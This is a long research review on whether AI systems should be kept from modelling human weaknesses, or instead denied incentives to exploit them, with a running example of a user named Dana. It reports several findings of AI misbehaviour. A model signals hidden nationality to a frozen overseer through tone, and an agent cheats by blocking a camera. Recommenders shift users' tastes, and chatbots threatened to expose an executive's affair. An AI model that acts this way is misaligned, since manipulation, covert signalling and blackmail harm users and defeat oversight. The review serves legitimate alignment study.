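A STEM AI could still be extremely valuable. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major diseases. In the 2021 conversation, Shah pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as evidence that AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people. But he would have bet against using this approach to train an AI to reason well about science in general, since learning from people is so much easier.

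STEM AI is the only one of Hubinger's eleven proposals that couldn't help with alignment research, because its safety depends on never modeling people or what they want. It might therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

### Systems trained on human text

Developers have mostly pursued AI that models people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes the stated goal of the leading AI companies as AI that can do anything a human can, including theoretical physics and handling social situations. The financial assistants that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026 depend on understanding their users. Systems like these already contain human models, so developers who wanted an AI without them would have to remove them after training, if that is possible, or build a separate system from different data.

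MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* lists subjects that are likely to make an AI dangerous sooner, including programming, human psychology, game theory and the prediction of individual people. It says all large language models currently learn these subjects in training. Even training only on scientific papers wouldn't be safe, because papers mention the wider world and contain enough detail to reveal a lot about the people who wrote them.

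MIRI suggests having a weak AI read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language, then training a new AI on the result. A sentence about researchers' surprise that a drug shrank tumours might become a dose and a measurement. The new AI wouldn't start out knowing about psychology, programming or even the existence of a larger world.

MIRI expects this to work only up to a point, because an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually become more intelligent in general and start to infer what lies outside its data. Developers would have to stop at the first warning sign, though they might find cures for cancer before then. MIRI considers even this project extremely dangerous, trusts very few people to run it, and would prefer to halt frontier AI development. It offers the idea as a thought experiment and reports no attempt to carry it out.

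The translation step would be difficult too. The weak AI has to understand human writing, so developers would still need one system with a human model, and they would have to trust it to remove every trace of the papers' authors. Medicine also includes facts about human weakness, since research on addiction, chronic pain and the placebo effect describes how people respond to rewards, suffering and suggestion. Developers would have to leave out that research or accept that their AI knew some of what it would need to influence people.

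## The case for restricting what the system is rewarded for instead of what it knows

If a capable AI will come to understand people no matter what its developers do, the developers may be better off making sure that it gains nothing by exploiting people. Paul Christiano's 2021 post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* discusses an idea close to Kumar and Garrabrant's and gives several reasons to expect that hiding information would fail.

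### Why information about people leaks

Christiano was worried about honesty. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions, and people grade its answers. The AI could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to predict what a person would say and give that answer, which Christiano calls the "instrumental policy". Both earn good grades as long as the graders are right. Now suppose Dana and the graders all believe she cancelled her gym membership, but the AI can see that the payments continue. An honest AI would mention the payments, while one following the instrumental policy would say she had cancelled.

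Christiano feared that an AI might learn to predict people more easily than it learns to answer honestly. Developers could try to prevent it from learning to predict people by telling it so little about them that it can't, and so answers honestly instead.

This would work if the AI had no information about people, but Christiano thinks some will inevitably leak. Anything people make is evidence of how they reason and which concepts they find natural. The AI could use this evidence to predict people's answers, but the evidence might not help it answer honestly, so a leak could favour the wrong policy. He thinks moderate leaks might be fine, but they would make him quite uncomfortable.

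An AI might also learn to translate its own picture of the world into the human one. Hiding information can't prevent this, because the training questions and answers already reveal enough about how people see the world. Thousands of graded answers about Dana's accounts, for example, would show what people count as a debt, a gift or a luxury.

His broader objection is that hiding facts is "security through obscurity", the engineers' term for protection that lasts only until someone works out what is hidden. AI systems are getting better at inferring facts about people, and those facts don't change. He strongly prefers methods that work even if the AI has a good model of people and of its own training.

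This also counts against Gorman and Armstrong's narrower restriction, since people's biases are a fixed set of facts too. It counts for less if the restriction is temporary. Christiano doesn't rule out hiding information either. He accepts that it defeats the particular arguments he had recently made about why honesty is hard to train. He could imagine returning to it if other approaches failed, but wrote that he was "not nearly that desperate yet."

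Another problem raised in the comments is how to check that an AI lacks the forbidden knowledge. Developers could train the AI against an adversary, a second program that inspects the AI's internal calculations and tries to extract facts about people. But if the adversary already knows those facts, its success doesn't show that the AI knows them. An adversary with little time or computing power might not know them, but the AI could learn the facts and hide them from the adversary.

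The credit-scoring method that Garrabrant mentioned avoids this problem because race differs between applicants, so the tester has something to find out. Developers can't repeat the training in worlds where human nature is different, but the test might still work for facts that vary between users, such as whether Dana in particular gives in to countdown clocks.

### Rewarding a system as if the person had not changed

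In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a way to train an AI so that it has no incentive to change people, even if it knows how. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs and preferences are examples. It is hard to specify, for instance, which preferences a recommender should give its users.

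Consider a news app that earns a point each time Dana clicks. Its choice of article affects its points along two causal chains:

- article shown → click today → points
- article shown → change in Dana's tastes → clicks tomorrow → points

The app has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive over Dana's tastes, because a chain runs from its choice, through her tastes, to its points. A path-specific objective leaves that chain out of the calculation. Training works roughly as follows:

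1. The designers decide which part of the world is delicate. Call it Z.
2. They choose a default action, such as showing a random article.
3. They forecast how Z would develop after the default action.
4. They score every action the system might take as if Z had developed in that way.
5. They train the system to maximise this score.

Ordinary training picks the action a with the highest U(a, Z_a), where U is the total reward and Z_a is what Z becomes after a. A path-specific objective uses U(a, Z_ā) instead, where ā is the default action.

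Here is an example with made-up numbers. If the app shows Dana articles on budgeting, she has a 60% chance of clicking today and the same chance tomorrow. If it shows her fashion, she has a 50% chance of clicking today, but seeing the articles makes her more interested in fashion, which raises her chance to 90% tomorrow. Ordinary training rewards the app more for fashion, which gets 1.4 expected clicks over the two days, compared with 1.2 for budgeting. If the score is calculated as if her tastes stayed the same, fashion gets only 1.0, so the app shows her budgeting.

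Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world where an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long way, because the short way then earns nothing even if it pushes him. This agent has the same options as the ordinary one and needs no extra rule against pushing people.

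If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. This is often sensible, but it leaves a gap in the method's protection against manipulation. Dana already has a weakness for countdown clocks, so an app can exploit it without changing her tastes. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the users' preferences and irrationalities never change, so a system with a path-specific objective that protected them would still recommend the cliff-hanger. To prevent this, designers would also have to treat passing states of mind, such as the urgency that the clock creates, as delicate.

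### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. The simulation trains many recommenders at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This favours recommenders that make their users' tastes more predictable, so the researchers changed the score used for selection.

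The researchers tried three forecasts of users' tastes. One kept tastes fixed at their starting point, one simulated how they would change under random recommendations, and one assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic would grow slightly at every step. All three slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, though the forecast based on random recommendations did marginally better, and none meaningfully reduced accuracy. The forecasts added less than 15% to training time. User loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended, because the researchers hadn't marked it as delicate.

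The drift didn't stop, however. Even random recommendations changed people's tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often. The method makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless, a condition the paper calls stability. In the paper's example, the articles a user would find most interesting, given what she already believes, would also radicalise her. A recommender with no incentive to change her beliefs would still show her those articles. The paper says that stability seems hard to prove and that several earlier proposals had implicitly relied on it.

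The score is also hard to calculate outside a simulation. No experiment on real people can measure it over more than one step without further assumptions, because nobody can show Dana a week of fashion articles and also let her tastes develop as if she had never seen them.

### Charging a recommender for changing its users

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them by accident. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore try to measure these changes and penalise them directly. An earlier version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), presents this as an alternative to "artificially stifling the capabilities of the system".

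They begin with records of what a recommender showed people and what those people chose. They train a user model on these records to estimate a person's current preferences and predict her next choice. To find out how a new recommender would affect her, they let it make a recommendation, have the user model simulate her choice, add that choice to her history, and repeat.

They then need to decide which changes are acceptable. Since they don't know what good changes look like, they choose two reference points that they somewhat trust: her initial preferences, and how her preferences would have developed under random recommendations, which they call natural shifts. The recommender earns points for how much she would like her choices under her current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. If it changes her tastes in ways that raise its score on the first measure, it loses points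 on the other two.

The experiment used simulated users who were easier to engage if they held certain preferences, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows average results over 1,000 users for recommenders trained directly on these simulated users. A short-sighted recommender optimizes only its next recommendation, while a far-sighted one optimizes long-term engagement.

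| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty was the most engaging, but users chose things that had slightly negative value by their original preferences. Adding the penalty largely prevented this.

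The higher total is less impressive because only the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it. Their engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company would notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalty also discourages some changes that people would welcome. If an assistant taught Dana to enjoy saving, it would lose points because random recommendations would never have taught her that.

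### Penalising influence requires predicting it

No one can penalize Dana's assistant for changing her without estimating how much it would change her. To train an AI not to manipulate people, Carroll and colleagues first had to build a response model, which predicts how to influence them. A restricted human model would exclude much of what that model contains.

Path-specific objectives require designers to know less about the user. If designers freeze Dana's tastes at their starting point, they have to know what she likes now but not how her tastes would change. If they use a default action, they have to predict how her tastes would change in response to it, which is still easier than predicting her response to everything the system might try. However, these methods don't account for side effects, and a frozen starting point becomes less realistic over time.

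More recent work still requires prediction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, one for the total shift and one for any single step. Both limits compare the person's preferences under the system with those they would have had under a baseline, so someone has to estimate the baseline.

These estimates also depend on how people react. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. A user who always clicks ends up with a weighted average of her original opinion and the one the platform promotes. If the weights are equal, a user who starts at −1 on a platform that promotes 1 ends at 0. A user who starts at the same point but gradually cuts down her use drifts back to −1. A response model based on the first user would greatly overestimate the platform's lasting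 effect on the second.

Carroll and colleagues' learned user model made its largest errors in evaluating the manipulative recommender, where accuracy mattered most. They repeated the training with this model in place of the simulated users. The far-sighted recommender without a penalty had a true total of 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. For the penalised recommender, the true total was 15.52 and the estimate was 15.15. The model still ranked the two correctly, but it greatly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

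### Whether the response model can stay in the lab

Designers might be able to keep the response model out of the product. In Carroll and colleagues' method, the user model simulates users during training, and a separate program, the recommender, turns a user's history into recommendations. Similarly, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note in a footnote that if the system can't observe part of the delicate state, the designer can do the estimating, provided the designer knows it.

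The finished recommender would still contain some information about people's weaknesses. To avoid exploiting Dana, it might learn not to show her countdown clocks after ten at night, which hints at where she is vulnerable. But that rule contains much less information about her than a simulator on which someone could test a hundred messages. For a narrow recommender that stops learning once it is released, this seems a workable compromise between restricting knowledge and restricting incentives.

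It offers much less protection with a large language model, which has already learned a great deal about people in pretraining. Carroll and colleagues used the same learned user model to train both the penalised recommender and the one that manipulated its users. This supports the view that incentives make the difference, since the designers knew the same things about users in both cases. It also means that the simulator would itself be dangerous, because anyone who had it could produce the manipulative version by removing the penalty.

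The system being trained may also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found a related problem while testing a method that leaves long-term planning to an overseer. The method rewards the AI for its current step and for how useful the overseer expects that step to be later, but not for what actually happens later, so the AI has no incentive to set up a trick for a later step, even if it knows one.

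In one of their tests, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than others, which let it infer the nationality when it made the decision. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

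The trick came back when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation. A frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and the result determined the approval. The model being trained learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. A simulated Dana could fail in the same way if an assistant learned to produce whatever makes the simulation report a harmless outcome. Human judgement is vulnerable too, because *MONA* leaves the AI with an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. *MONA* also doesn't prevent harm done in a single step, such as telling a user what she wants to hear or showing her a countdown clock.

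*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced a perfect overseer with a learned one in a small simulated world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original results, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with a perfect overseer. The best learned overseer also prevented cheating, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the training runs lasted at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe, because an agent that rarely manages to do anything will also rarely cheat.

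### When the incentive is wrong

Supporters of restricting knowledge can reply that this approach depends on getting the incentive right. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites two sets of experiments in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people. If the reward is wrong, an AI that already knows Dana's weaknesses can use them against her, while one that doesn't must first discover them, as in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation.

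The company's interests may also differ from Dana's, so a reward that works as the company intended can still harm her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses a user whose impulsive choices don't match her real interests and an algorithm that maximises engagement. She can train the algorithm to serve her, for instance by refusing to click on things she will regret, but only if she plans far enough ahead. The threshold differs between users, and below it the algorithm aligns her behaviour with its own objective instead. The people who most need protection from their impulses may therefore be the least able to correct the incentive themselves.

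Even a well-chosen incentive may not determine how an AI behaves after training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites evidence from production systems that a model that learns to exploit its reward in one setting can go on to misbehave more broadly. Developers also cannot rely on describing the incentive to the model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading language models on six tasks and found that incentives affected their behaviour in bargaining and committee tasks, where the incentives were built into the task. As the researchers had predicted, the incentive had little effect in an inbox-sorting task, where the prompt merely stated it. Telling an assistant that it earns nothing from Dana's purchases may not change its behaviour much if its training rewarded sales.

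These failures are a good reason to want a second safeguard, but withholding knowledge can provide only limited protection, for the reasons Christiano gives. General facts about human weakness are the hardest to withhold from a language model and the easiest for it to infer. Facts about one person are easier to withhold. A developer who isn't sure of an assistant's incentives can decline to give it Dana's browsing history. The assistant will then have to learn about the boots some other way, and its advice about her spending will be worse.

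## Where to draw the line between values and vulnerabilities

A developer who withholds Dana's browsing history has already judged which facts about her are dangerous. A restricted human model requires many such judgements, and Gorman and Armstrong's simulation avoided them by labelling every feature as a preference or an irrationality in advance. Outside a simulation, developers could draw the line in at least three ways:

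- **By content.** A system may hold facts about what people want, but not facts about where they are weak. Dana's assistant could know about her savings cushion but not about the countdown clocks.
- **By use.** A system may know anything, but it must not influence people in ways that get round their judgement. The assistant could know about the clocks as long as it never uses one on her.
- **By consent.** A system may do whatever the person would accept on learning of it. Dana would probably accept the 24-hour wait even if the assistant told her it had noticed that she buys on impulse. She probably wouldn't accept the clock.

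Only the content line limits what a system knows, so the proposal for a restricted human model depends on it. The other two lines require us to say which influences are wrong, and the people who have tried to define manipulation disagree about that.

### Hidden influence

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, some as pressure that falls short of coercion, and some as trickery. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a version of the trickery view, defining manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

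Persuasion and coercion are both done openly. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can evaluate, while coercion leaves her only one rational option. Lying is a special case of manipulation, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by pretending that a parent is about to visit.

This definition is a poor basis for a content line, even though it mentions weaknesses, because Susser and colleagues have a broad idea of what a weakness is. Besides common biases, they say that a person's particular fears, anxieties, hopes and desires can all be used to steer her. Dana's wish for a cushion comes from a fear of losing her job, so a developer who withheld everything on their list would have to withhold much of what she values. They object to hidden targeting, which concerns how knowledge about a person is used.

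A case they describe shows the difference. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, which would be a good defence under a use line but would not count as one under a content line.

They judge nudges, which are changes to how someone presents a choice, by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or help correct it. A nutrition label is fine. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though the benefit might justify it. Dana's 24-hour wait is like the label if the assistant explains why it suggests waiting.

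The countdown clock is a more awkward case, because Dana can see it. But she can't see that the shop chose the boots and the late hour because of what it knows about her. If she found out and bought them anyway, then by the definition the shop wouldn't have manipulated her. This looks like a gap, since knowing about a weakness doesn't always remove it.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes Susser and colleagues' claim that manipulation takes away autonomy. It argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, and that experiments are needed to determine whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If this is right, drawing the line by how knowledge about people is used requires evidence of how a technique affects people's judgement, as well as a description of the technique.

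### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four things that a definition of manipulation might include, but doesn't give a single definition. The four have different implications for what a system may know.

Designers can remove a system's incentive to influence people without restricting what it knows. They can also hide the incentive by having the system plan with a deliberately wrong causal model, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user. Carroll and colleagues count path-specific objectives as an example of this second approach. The wrong causal model amounts to a gap in the system's response model, so restricting incentives can overlap with restricting knowledge.

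Intent is harder to define in a machine. One definition, inspired by criminal law, has four conditions: the system has alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. Foreseeing how Dana will react requires a response model, so by this definition an assistant without one couldn't manipulate her intentionally, though it could still do so recklessly. On another view, a manipulator only has to pursue an aim without caring how. A recommender that learns by trial and error that countdown clocks get clicks would fit that description, even if its developers had initially withheld every fact about human weakness from it.

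Covertness is difficult to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them encourages them to say yes. Also, few people understand recommender systems, so much of what these systems do may already be covert.

One definition of harm they cite is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Banning only harmful influence would let a system know anything, and even trick people as long as they ended up better off.

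### European law and Google DeepMind's tests

The EU's AI Act has banned two such practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system substantially distorts someone's behaviour, intentionally or not, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

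The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that a vulnerability can be any cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that affects a person's ability to make informed decisions. Exploiting it means using it in a harmful way. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act protects a much smaller group than this definition suggests. People in extreme poverty are covered, and people who are heavily in debt or temporarily unemployed may be. Lonely people aren't covered as a group, because anyone can be lonely, though a system that exploits loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a).

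The Act therefore draws the line according to how a system uses information about people and how much harm is likely to result. The guidelines allow a bank's system to consider clients' age or finances to protect those who are vulnerable. The example closest to Dana's boots is an advertising system that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but the Act would ban it only if significant harm was likely. Selling Dana one pair of boots this way would be unlikely to meet that threshold, but a stream of such offers to someone deep in debt might.

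The Commission goes further than Susser and colleagues on awareness, since Article 5(1)(a) can also cover people who notice an influence but can't resist it. Consent also matters, so an app that teaches a language with subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it discloses them and the learner freely agrees.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation without a threshold of harm. It defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It counts this as a harm in itself, called process harm, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or action in a way that goes against her interests.

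To measure process harm, the researchers looked for eight cues in a model's replies, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. False urgency would include a countdown clock that restarts whenever it reaches zero. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while the others read a set of cards. In some conversations, the researchers instructed the model to manipulate. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, and told it not to deceive anyone.

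In the policy conversations, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when not. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds or actions on policy, though the instructed model did better on some measures in finance and health. These results don't show how often the cues themselves worked, because the measure of success also includes honest persuasion. But they suggest that counting cues is a poor way to tell whether anyone's judgement was undermined.

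This is a serious problem for a use line, which is only as good as the means of checking it. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, the models that manipulated most on one task weren't reliably the worst on another. The scoring also relied on information that real conversations don't include, such as the true specifications of a product. A content line is attractive partly because developers could at least try to apply it before anyone uses the system.

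### Three hard cases

A man whose wife died in the spring talks to an assistant most evenings. The assistant learns that he wants to keep her memory alive and that Sundays are the worst. A line drawn by content, allowing values and excluding vulnerabilities, would let it know about his love for his wife but not about Sundays. It would be less able to suggest that he call his sister on a Sunday, but it would still know enough to sell him a chatbot that imitates his wife.

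A line based on use separates the suggestion about his sister from an offer timed for Sunday evening. It works less well for a companion chatbot, which may use the same sentences to comfort him and keep him subscribed. A line based on consent doesn't settle how much his acceptance should count if he fully understands how the imitation of his wife works but accepts it because he is grieving. The Commission's reasoning about loneliness suggests that bereavement alone wouldn't bring him under Article 5(1)(b).

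A content line works even worse for a gambler who wants to stop but usually gives in on payday. His assistant could learn his goal but not when he was likely to abandon it. It could recommend software that blocks betting sites, but it couldn't time a reminder for payday.

A use line allows the reminder but rules out tricks, even ones that would serve his own goal, such as secretly slowing down the betting site until he loses interest. Akbulut and colleagues would presumably call this process harm. The Commission's guidelines are more lenient about a similar case. They say that a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

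Consent seems the most natural test, since the gambler can ask for help. But he may ask on Tuesday to be blocked from gambling, then demand the block's removal on Friday, when his wages arrive. Someone has to decide which request counts. The gambler can make that decision easier by asking on Tuesday for a block that nobody can lift until Monday.

The last case is a mother's fear for her small son. Her fear is part of how she values his safety, so a developer can't classify it as a weakness without leaving out much of what she cares about. But she may also worry too much about kidnappers and too little about the stairs, and those errors belong to the planner rather than to her values. To separate the errors from the value, someone would have to decide how afraid she ought to be.

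If the line is drawn at use, the assistant could tell her that the manufacturer has recalled her car seat. The news would frighten her, but it would also give her a good reason to act. A baby monitor advertisement showing an empty cot appeals to the same fear without giving her such a reason. A check for appeals to fear alone might flag both, so it also has to test whether the danger is real.

She would presumably accept the recall notice even after learning that the assistant had put it first because it would alarm her. She might also accept the advertisement if it had made her anxious enough to feel grateful for the monitor. A line based on consent therefore needs a way to discount approval that the influence itself produced, and that requires deciding which changes in a person's preferences are legitimate.

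### Values are also levers

A kidnapper who knows that a mother loves her son can exploit her without knowing anything about her biases. This is a strong objection to any line that separates values from vulnerabilities by content, because whoever knows what a person cares about knows what to threaten and what to offer.

Gorman and Armstrong's bargaining argument is that a system which knows only your values has to offer you something in return. This still holds for offers, but the system may have to give you very little if it knows your values well. Suppose Dana would pay up to $80 for a concert ticket that costs the seller $50. A seller who doesn't know her limit might ask for $60, leaving her $20 better off. A seller who knows it can ask for $79, leaving her $1 better off.

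The argument doesn't cover threats. Suppose someone gets hold of family photos that are worth $500 to Dana and threatens to delete them unless she pays him $400. Paying leaves her $100 better off than refusing, but $400 worse off than if he had never contacted her. Under the definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues cite, the threat is harmful but the ticket offer isn't.

Threats also expose a weakness in the use line. Dana's judgement works well when she pays for the photos, so a rule against bypassing people's judgement wouldn't forbid the threat. Susser and colleagues would call the threat coercion, and a use line needs a separate rule against coercion.

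A better reply to the objection is that a threat usually requires power. An assistant that can only send messages can't delete Dana's photos, but it can show her a countdown clock. This difference matters most for systems with limited power, which Gorman and Armstrong had in mind. Threats are also visible, so the victim can refuse or call the police. But some threats require little power. The chatbots that threatened to expose an executive's affair only needed to be able to read his emails and write one themselves.

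*Thoughts on Human Models* warns that blackmailers can also target an AI that cares about people's values. A criminal might tell Dana's assistant that he will ruin her credit rating unless it transfers $1,000, and Dana might never hear about it. A more accurate model of her values makes this threat more effective, which counts against Gorman and Armstrong's advice to learn as much about R as possible. Developers could train the assistant never to give in, which would give criminals less reason to try, but this restricts its behavior rather than its knowledge.

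### Care requires recognising vulnerability

The other main objection is that looking after someone requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. Ward (2025) makes the general point in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that better theory of mind may help AI systems cooperate with people but may also lead to deception and manipulation. An assistant that can't recognise a gambling problem may help the gambler compare odds, and one that can't recognise grief may suggest a romantic weekend to a widower for his wedding anniversary.

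The European Commission relies on such recognition in several places. It approves of systems that notice when drivers are drowsy and tell them to rest. It also warns that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. To act on that warning, a provider must either have some idea of which users are children or treat everyone as a child.

One possible reply is to treat everyone alike. A shop could stop using countdown clocks, and an assistant could suggest a 24-hour wait to every user. The designers would have to understand impulse buying, but the assistant wouldn't have to know that Dana is prone to it. This works well for protections that barely inconvenience other people. It wouldn't help the widower on Sundays, and a payday block on betting for everyone would annoy people who gamble without problems.

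Developers could also put the knowledge in a separate program that looks for signs of distress and sends the assistant only an instruction to take care. The assistant would learn much less than it would from a full profile. But the program would still contain a model of people's weaknesses, and a badly motivated assistant could treat the instruction as a sign that the person was an easy target.

Or the assistant could learn about weaknesses only from the people who have them. The gambler can tell it about paydays and ask it to forget them later. This works for someone like Beth, who planned her route around the doughnut shop, but it doesn't help Alice, who didn't foresee the temptation.

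These replies preserve part of the content line by limiting how much detail the assistant has about a particular person's weaknesses, without excluding weaknesses as a category. This limit is easier to defend than a full exclusion, especially when nobody can yet check how the system uses the information. But the assistant will sometimes fail to notice when a person needs help.

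## Whether values can be learned from behaviour without learning biases

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an AI can't infer people's values from their behaviour alone, no matter how much of it the AI sees. A mother's fear for her son, for example, contains both a value and some errors, and years of watching her wouldn't be enough to separate them. The AI has to start with assumptions about how people's choices depart from their values. This is awkward for a restricted human model, which was supposed to leave out knowledge of those departures.

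### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Suppose Dana takes cake from a buffet that also has fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Values (R) | Planner (p) | What would help her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational cake-lover | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Takes what she values most | Offering cake |
| Fruit-lover with poor self-control | Cake 0, fruit 1 | Takes whatever is most tempting | Keeping the cake out of sight |
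| Perfectly anti-rational fruit-lover | Cake 0, fruit 1 | Takes what she values least | Offering only fruit |

The third explanation is absurd, but it predicts her choice as well as the others do.

More observation doesn't settle the matter. If Dana orders fruit for next week and then takes cake on the day, her behaviour suggests poor self-control, but it also fits a rational person who values fruit when ordering ahead and cake at buffets, because R can assign different values in different situations. If she says she regrets the cake, her remark is one more action to explain, and perhaps she values sounding health-conscious.

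Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever R is. An AI could therefore conclude that a person wants to go bankrupt and still fit their behaviour exactly, as long as it also models them as acting without regard to what they want.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity about rewards. Some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which choice is best. Some of it disappears if the AI can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between values and planner can remain even across many environments, because the AI doesn't know how rational the person is.

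Economists face a similar problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, her beliefs and how heavily she discounts the future. In its model, if Dana takes cake over fruit 80% of the time, the total value of cake to her exceeds that of fruit by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. We can't tell from this figure how much of the difference comes from enjoying the cake now and how much from what she expects to happen later.

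### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three explanations of Dana's behaviour that are useless but very short:

- She values nothing, and her planner is a fixed list of what she does in each situation.
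- She values doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any correct pair of values and planner is enough to compute Dana's behaviour, so no correct pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three useless pairs is only slightly longer than this minimum. For example, if describing everything Dana does took 1,000,000 bits, a useless pair might take 1,000,100.

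A sensible pair probably takes many more, because it has to contain facts about her biases that her behaviour doesn't reveal. For example, experiments have found that people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include its strength for each. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so anyone who picks a pair adds their own judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

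Simplicity provably can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R explain the person's behaviour, so does −R combined with a planner that minimises reward wherever p would maximise it. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because its program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

The results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

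Gorman and Armstrong summarise the difficulty as

H(R, p) > H(π)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose an AI considers it equally likely that Dana prefers cake or fruit, and equally likely that she takes what she values most or what she values least. There are four possibilities, so the AI needs two bits to identify the right one. Her choice between cake and fruit provides only one. If she takes the cake, the AI still can't tell a rational cake-lover from an anti-rational fruit-lover.

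The missing information has to come from what both papers call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a reasonable choice. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to stay in. She may want money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better cards. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which is true, provided that a variable with a name like "probability of winning" actually represents her estimate of that probability. If Alice is human, someone would have to find and interpret the equivalent in her brain.

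### Assuming biases and learning them

The usual assumption that people act optimally apart from random noise rules out an anti-rational Dana without listing any biases. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an AI must study human weakness in detail.

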